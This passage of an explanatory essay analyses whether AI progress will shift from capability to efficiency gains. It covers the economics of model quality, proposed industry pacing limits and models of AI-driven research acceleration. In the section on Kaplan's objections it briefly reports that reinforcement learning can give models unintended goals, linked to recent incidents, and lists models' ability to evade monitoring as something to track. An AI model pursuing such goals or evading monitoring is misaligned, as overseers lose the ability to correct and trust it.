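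Peter Gostev of Arena AI, a company that compares models, points out that a cheap model may also need several attempts at a task. For example, if checking is free, a model that charges $1 per try and succeeds 20% of the time costs an average of $5 per finished task, while one that charges $3 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33. If a person has to spend $10 worth of time checking each try, the averages rise to $55 and about $14.

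### When better performance is worth more

The economic version of the claim assumes that extra quality has no value once a job is done well enough. A computer vision study, the source of the 23% in Acemoglu's calculation, makes this assumption explicit. Its researchers ask whether a system as accurate as a firm's workers would cost less than the workers do, and two of them summarise the study in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*.

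The paper's example is a bakery with five bakers, who each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of the job checking food quality. A vision system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. In this framework, the saving can't exceed the bakers' wages for the task, so a system that never missed a bad ingredient would be worth no more than one that matched the bakers.

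That is reasonable for a bakery, but it means the framework can't show whether buyers want performance above human level, because it gives such performance no value. It does show that efficiency gains have diminishing returns too, since costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise steadily. A change in how firms buy the systems could matter more, because the share could rise from 23% to as much as 88% if suppliers spread the cost over whole industries.

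#### Expensive mistakes

For many other tasks, the value of quality depends on what a mistake costs. A better model is worth its higher price if

extra price < reduction in failure rate × cost of a failure

If one model costs $1 per task and fails on 5% of tasks, and another costs $20 per task and fails on 1%, the second is worth its price when a failure costs more than $475. A bad film recommendation costs almost nothing, while a missed clause in a contract could cost millions.

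By the same formula, demand for further improvement tends to shrink. If the next model costs another $19 and lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, it is worth buying only when a failure costs more than about $2,100, which is true of fewer tasks. The "good enough" argument is therefore right about a growing share of ordinary work, even if some buyers would pay for each new improvement.

#### Contests

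In a contest, how good a model has to be depends on what the other side uses. Raising the chance of winning a $10 million lawsuit from 50% to 52% is worth $200,000, which would pay for a very expensive model. If the other side buys the same model, the chances return to 50%, but neither side can safely go back to a cheaper model.

Once every financial trading firm uses a model that is better than any human trader, matching the best human is no longer enough to compete. Firms would still pay for a better model, although much of the gain would come at other firms' expense.

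In computer security, a defender whose model was good enough last year may need a better one as soon as attackers get one. AI agents can now discover and exploit flaws in real software, according to a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies.

#### Discoveries

A cheaper model is no substitute when only the best model can make a discovery. A model that cost a hundredth as much as OpenAI's Astra would not have been good value if it had solved none of the ten open problems.

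Demand for discoveries is limited in another way, though. Once someone proves a theorem, everyone can use it for free, and the person who wanted the proof may have a small budget. A drug company is a better customer because a patent lets it keep much of the reward from a discovery. Such customers could support a market for frontier models even if they made up a tiny share of usage.

### What speed and price cannot buy

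If AI does eight hours of a ten-hour job, even unlimited speed leaves two hours of human work, so the whole job gets only five times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

Here a is the share of working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster the AI works than a person.

| AI's speed compared with a person's | Speed-up if AI does 8 of the 10 hours | Speed-up if AI does 9 of the 10 hours |
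|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 |

An AI that does nine hours of a person's work at 10 times human speed saves 8.1 hours, which is more than the eight saved by an AI that does eight hours of the work instantly. The slower AI helps more because it can do an extra hour of the work, which is a capability gain.

The same limit applies to price. Suppose the person earns $100 an hour and AI costs 3% as much, which was METR's median figure for successful attempts. The job then costs $224, including $24 for AI. Making AI free would save the employer 11%, while having it also do the ninth hour of work at the same rate would save 43%.

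If AI is more expensive, making it cheaper can save buyers more than extending what it can do. At 15% of the human cost, which is closer to what Witkin's objection implies, making AI free would save 38%, while having it do the ninth hour of work would save 27%. So lower prices matter most while AI makes up much of the bill. As AI gets cheaper, human work becomes a larger share of the cost, and buyers gain more from new abilities than from another price cut. For jobs that AI can only partly do, this is the opposite of what the "good enough" argument implies.

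#### The same problem in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, applies a more general version of the ten-hour job to research. In its model, progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. A laboratory can also move money between tasks, which makes bottlenecks less severe than in the ten-hour job.

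In this model, doubling a machine's productivity has the same effect as halving its price, because only the ratio of productivity to price matters. Taking over new tasks has a separate effect.

In Jones's main example, machines start with half of all research tasks and a third of the spending, and bottlenecks are fairly strong. On those assumptions his formula simplifies to

increase in progress = 2.25 ÷ ((1 − ρ/2) ÷ √λ + ρ)²

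where λ is how many times more productive machines become and ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. The table gives the rate of progress as a multiple of today's, for the same budget.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no more productive | 10 times more productive | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

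Making machines more productive and having them take over more human tasks each speed up progress much less alone than together. If people still did all their present tasks, infinitely productive machines would only a little more than double the rate of progress. If machines took over 90% of those tasks but were no more productive than today, the rate would only double. Both changes together could increase it 225-fold.

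AI is also only one kind of research machine. If it does half of the work now done by machines, and microscopes, telescopes and other equipment do the rest, unlimited AI productivity would by itself raise the rate of progress by just 44%.

These figures are illustrative because Jones assumes the strength of the bottlenecks instead of measuring it. With weaker bottlenecks, better machines would achieve more. Jones also assumes that people can do every research task, so the model leaves out discoveries that only a machine could make. Jones expects potentially enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design but modest ones in drug development, where experiments take up much of the work. The record of mathematics in 2026 fits that expectation.

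### Could developers choose to limit capability?

Developers could also agree to hold capability back. Progress might then shift to efficiency even if buyers wanted more capable models and developers were technically able to build them.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they want to control the pace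 of progress rather than end it.

Human ability would then help set a limit on AI for the first time, though the limit would come from an agreement. The proposal leaves out most of what an agreement would need to work, including what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen if one didn't.

Its suggested measure is perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale. About a week earlier, Pachocki had proposed common limits based on perplexity. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's measure falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. But someone would still have to work out how far ahead of people a model with a given loss would be.

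#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to relying on pretraining loss:

- It misses gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
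- Developers could easily evade it by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable.
- It would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals that people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

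Anthropic has a stake in which measure is used. Davidmanheim points out that its models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. A limit on loss per token that ignored this difference would stop the second model first. Measuring loss per character would fix that problem, but not the ones Kaplan raises.

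Outside forecasters share some of his concerns. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. They support the proposal despite its faults because companies could improve a common standard once they had one.

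In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress in capability would continue under a limit on loss. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier (range 35 to 75%). If the best closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

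#### Progress stored up behind a limit

An agreed limit also differs from a real performance ceiling because companies can lift it. Suppose the ceiling of 95 in the earlier worked example were an agreed limit. Once the leader reached it, further research would again only save money, which would look to an outsider like a shift to efficiency. But if the companies lifted the limit after three years, the leader could spend its full budget again and score 104.3 with its next model.

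Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. It could also help other developers if somebody leaked or stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research into better training methods as well, which would slow gains in both efficiency and capability.

#### A six-week delay

Anthropic has already slowed down slightly without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. No incident prompted the delay.

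Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because the race and the delay to dangerous capabilities are different things. Anthropic could lose much of its lead in six weeks, but its research continues in the meantime, so better methods can make up most of the lost time.

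The same model of AI progress gives a larger effect for another of Amodei's proposals, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI system to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days. These effects are modest because researchers would keep working with the previous system, which would be only slightly worse. The estimates all depend on the same model, so they don't confirm one another.

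A longer slowdown would probably require competitors to agree to it. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure is evidence against the economic version of the claim. If developers thought nobody would buy better performance, they could stop paying for it without losing anything, and wouldn't need an agreement to hold one another back. They might be wrong about what customers will pay for, but they also use their best models themselves for AI research.

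## If AI does AI research, are efficiency gains enough?

Another argument for a slowdown near human level rests on people doing the research, so AI companies' use of their own models for research is relevant to it. Researchers may find it much harder to improve a system once it understands a subject better than they do, because they can no longer tell which changes are improvements. On this view, human level matters only because the researchers are human, and a more intelligent species would slow down near its own level instead.

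Chess is a counterexample to the strong form of this argument. Stockfish's developers kept improving a program that already beat everyone, because they could test each change in thousands of games. The argument is more plausible for work that requires judgement. An AI developer can measure whether a new training method works, but has to guess which of a hundred untried ideas deserves a month of computing time.

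The argument weakens if AI does the research. Each generation of AI researchers could design a better one. Even if they never surpassed good human researchers, efficiency gains could make them far more numerous. Suppose a company's computers can do the work of 1,000 researchers. If a discovery cuts the computation each one needs by 90%, the same computers can do the work of 10,000. The additional researchers might find ways to make models more capable, so a period of efficiency gains alone could lead to new gains in capability.

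Whether efficiency gains are enough depends on how much of the research AI can do, and on whether the extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down.

### How much research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how well agents do the tasks that the company's researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

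Researchers choose what to delegate, so the 46% figure doesn't mean AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed since March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers got better at picking suitable tasks, and understate it if researchers became more ambitious.

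Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. That code partly determines how much a model costs to run, so agents seem to be weak at some of the work that produces efficiency gains.

Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. Running time is a poor measure of the value of the results, but a survey of 101 people gives a rough idea of it. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to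 the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents would have to raise each remaining person's output by about two-thirds to make up for the lost staff.

People supplied most of the ideas until recently. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' judgement, and when they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

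Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Weighted by working time, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Claude produced some of the underlying ratings. By either company's measure, AI does a substantial part of the research, but people still do most of it.

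### Tadepalli's model

Economists often treat research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do however many copies of it are running:

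1. AI can do a share α of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls its capability. People can do all of them.
2. A fixed stock of computers runs the AI researchers. Efficiency is how much work each unit of computation does on the tasks that AI can do, so doubling efficiency doubles the supply of AI labour.
3. The company divides its staff and AI labour among the tasks to get as much research as possible. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.
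4. The research improves AI technology, which raises both capability and efficiency.
5. Each further improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers have already used up some of the easiest ideas.

Steps 4 and 5 have opposite effects on the pace of AI progress. If step 4 is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up without more staff or computers, which Tadepalli calls a software intelligence explosion. If step 4 is too weak, progress slows down.

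The amount of research that a company can do, R, depends on its staff, L, and its AI labour, X, both counted in researchers:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, with zero meaning it can't at all. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. The formula applies as long as each automated task gets more labour than each human one. Once AI can do so many tasks that it no longer has enough labour for this, people return to some of the automated tasks, and R is L + X.

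The table applies this to a company with 100 human researchers.

| AI labour, in researchers | AI can do half of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 550 | 6,800 | 10,100 |
| Unlimited | 590 | 36,700 | 13 million |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency gives the company less than six times the research capacity of its staff alone. As in Jones's model, the tasks left to people limit its total capacity.

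Capability gains alone fail for a different reason. As Tadepalli defines capability, improving it doesn't add any AI researchers, and a company can't do more research than its people and AI researchers can supply together. If its computers supply 1,000 researchers' worth of labour, raising AI's share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds almost no research, because the same labour is spread over more tasks.

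So efficiency gains aren't enough by themselves. In the model, AI can set off a self-sustaining acceleration without doing any task better than people, as long as it takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and keeps getting cheaper.

### Is progress fast enough?

Efficiency and capability must each improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures this with a return for each. Efficiency has a return above one if it more than doubles when total research effort doubles, and the gain is then more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. The return for capability is measured the same way, using the research the company could do with unlimited AI labour (the bottom row of the table). Acceleration requires both returns to be above one.

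Tadepalli estimates them from recent growth rates:

efficiency return = e ÷ g

capability return = (k × s × h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × g)

| Input | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| e: growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| g: growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| h: growth in the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| s: share of h that comes from better methods | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k: how quickly long tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
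| σ: how easily tasks replace one another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 0.86 means staff numbers grow 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. At that return, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that acceleration requires.

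The capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates AI's share of them from METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. If k is 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. Only growth that comes from better methods counts, because the model assumes the company gets no more computers.

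Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, with inputs drawn at random from distributions based on these ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and Tadepalli warns that data this noisy can't support a precise probability, so the figure is not a forecast. A more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. So if progress fails to accelerate, slow efficiency gains are the more likely cause.

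This is nearly the reverse of the claim that AI will soon have plenty of efficiency gains and few capability gains. By the main estimates, a 6% cut in the efficiency return would prevent acceleration, while the capability return would have to fall by about 70%. A company that reached an agreed limit on capability, of the kind AI companies have discussed, could still make its AI cheaper, but in this model that alone would not sustain an acceleration.

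The answer depends on how fast efficiency is growing, and the evidence on that is poor. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling price of running open models and a sixth to each of the others. Using only the price data would raise the efficiency return to 1.36. Using only the lowest estimate, which counts training improvements that help small and large projects equally, would cut it to about 0.1. Progress accelerated in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

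### What the model counts and what it leaves out

#### Better work counts as cheaper work

When AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, so the problem of the students and Radford arises again within each task. Tadepalli admits this but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

Anyone who thinks superhuman performance matters will disagree that efficiency gains are enough. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without proving it, and it is far from clear that ten times as many would have succeeded. Choosing what to work on is an even better example of a problem that more researchers may not solve. If a company spends a year on the wrong approach, extra researchers mostly speed up work on that approach.

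Under this definition, the efficiency that Tadepalli finds to be the tighter limit includes AI becoming better than the best people at research tasks. But the data behind the estimate measure the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so they miss work that no earlier model could have done at any price. If AI developed superhuman judgement about research, that would loosen the tighter limit, and the estimate of 1.07 would be too low. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out acceleration from this kind of judgement.

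The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But on the *TASTE* test of safety proposals, newer models did little better than chance in November. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, because Anthropic's comparison concerned its own researchers' work on AI, while *TASTE* tests judgement of the merits of whole projects.

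#### Experiments need computers too

In Tadepalli's model, computation is used only to run AI researchers. But AI research also needs computation to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company has ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips for testing ideas, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments.

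How much that matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In a study that both papers use, Whitfill and Wu found that labour easily replaced computation when they counted all research computation, but could not replace it at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models. A clever researcher may learn a lot from small experiments, but some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

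Tadepalli partly allows for this at one end of the range for research growth. If experimental computation counts as a research input, inputs have been growing at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The efficiency return is then 0.80, and progress doesn't accelerate. A reasonable change in what counts as research therefore reverses the main result.

#### The data end too early

The model uses time-horizon data with a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Kinniment and colleagues have since found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With the other inputs unchanged, the shorter doubling time raises the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1. This doesn't change the main result because that return was already well above one.

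Newer efficiency data could matter much more, because the price data stop in November 2025, before the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining. If better methods caused most of that improvement and also made models cheaper to run, the efficiency return may now be well above 1.07. But companies also used far more AI labour in 2026, so research effort may have grown much faster than staff numbers, which would lower the return.

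#### Length is a poor guide to what AI can do

The estimate of k, which converts longer time horizons into a larger share of research tasks, depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, which is less than the best models' current time horizon. If Tadepalli includes tasks that took more than one hour, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. The capability return would then be about 1.4, which is still above one but less comfortably.

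A bigger problem is the assumption that length alone determines whether AI can do a task. OpenAI's agents were about three times as successful at watching training runs as at writing code to run models, and differences in task length probably don't explain all of that gap. If AI still can't do some short tasks because they need judgement, human work will remain a bottleneck for longer than you would predict from the time horizon.

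### A model in which efficiency becomes capability

Cunningham and colleagues use "efficiency" differently in their model, to mean how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given capability. In what they call the core feedback loop, better training methods produce a more capable AI system on the same computers, and that system does more research and finds better methods. Efficiency and capability are two stages of this loop, so progress never has to shift from one to the other.

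The loop speeds up if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (points of capability from better methods) > 1

The first is the growth of training efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year, so the return is 1. The third number comes from Epoch AI's capability index, on which a tenfold increase in training computation goes with about 15 more points. Measured in natural logarithms, that is 6.5. The second number is the hardest to measure, so they work out how large it would have to be:

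1 × (extra research per point) × 6.5 > 1

Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

So far the gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research.

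However, 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each point has recently been worth more than the one before. If the gain per point had started at zero and risen steadily, it would have ended at nearly twice the average, which is above the threshold. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the engineers' fourfold figure is accurate.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention a higher estimate, in which methods across all stages of development improve tenfold a year. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. Acceleration would then already have started, based on the same evidence about engineers.

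#### How many weak researchers equal a strong one?

Instead of treating quality and quantity as simply interchangeable, Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating an exchange rate between them. Older data imply that one more point of capability is worth roughly 15 to 30% more copies of the model. How much this adds to research as a whole depends on how much of its budget a company spends on running AI researchers:

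extra research per point = exchange rate × share of the research budget spent on AI labour

Even at the top exchange rate of 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on AI labour to reach the threshold of 0.15. No company publishes that share. It was probably low until recently, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

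The exchange rate has the same weakness as Tadepalli's treatment of quality, because under both, enough copies of a poor model equal a good one. The rate comes from tasks that models of different strengths could all do to some extent, so it can't be used to estimate how many copies of a weaker model would have found a proof that only the strongest one found.

#### Bursts and bottlenecks

An acceleration could begin and then stop, because AI may be very good at improving one part of a system and no help with another. As with the ten-hour job, the part that AI can't improve limits the total gain. If that part is half the cost of training a model, AI can't cut the total by more than half.

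Some parts also have limits on how much they can improve. If the programs that do a model's basic arithmetic already use half of a chip's capacity, they can at most double in speed on that chip. Agents will probably do this kind of work early and well because it is easy to check, but some of the fastest gains may also be the first to run out.

A shortage of training computation could stop the loop too. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is

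C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training computation. Better methods help until A equals T, and then do nothing until the company gets more computers. The experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, because they found that the most important improvements in methods helped large projects much more than small ones. But developers may have found methods that suit large projects because those were the projects they had. If they were short of computers, AI researchers might look for methods that work better at a fixed size.

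In practice, AI companies do get more computers. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips, data and staff. Both models leave this out of their main calculations, so progress could keep accelerating even if neither condition held, as long as revenue and investment grew fast enough.

#### Acceleration in some fields only

Research on algorithms needs a narrower set of skills than the economy does. A model could become far better than people at finding faster algorithms, and so speed up its own development, without becoming much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The narrow acceleration would probably extend to software, games and mathematics, where results are easy to check.

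If that happened, efficiency gains in AI research would produce superhuman performance in some fields while others stayed near human level. A narrow system might then discover a more general technique, such as one that lets models learn from far fewer examples. That would help most where feedback is slow, because a system that needs ten cases instead of ten thousand can learn from the few outcomes a hospital or court sees in a year.
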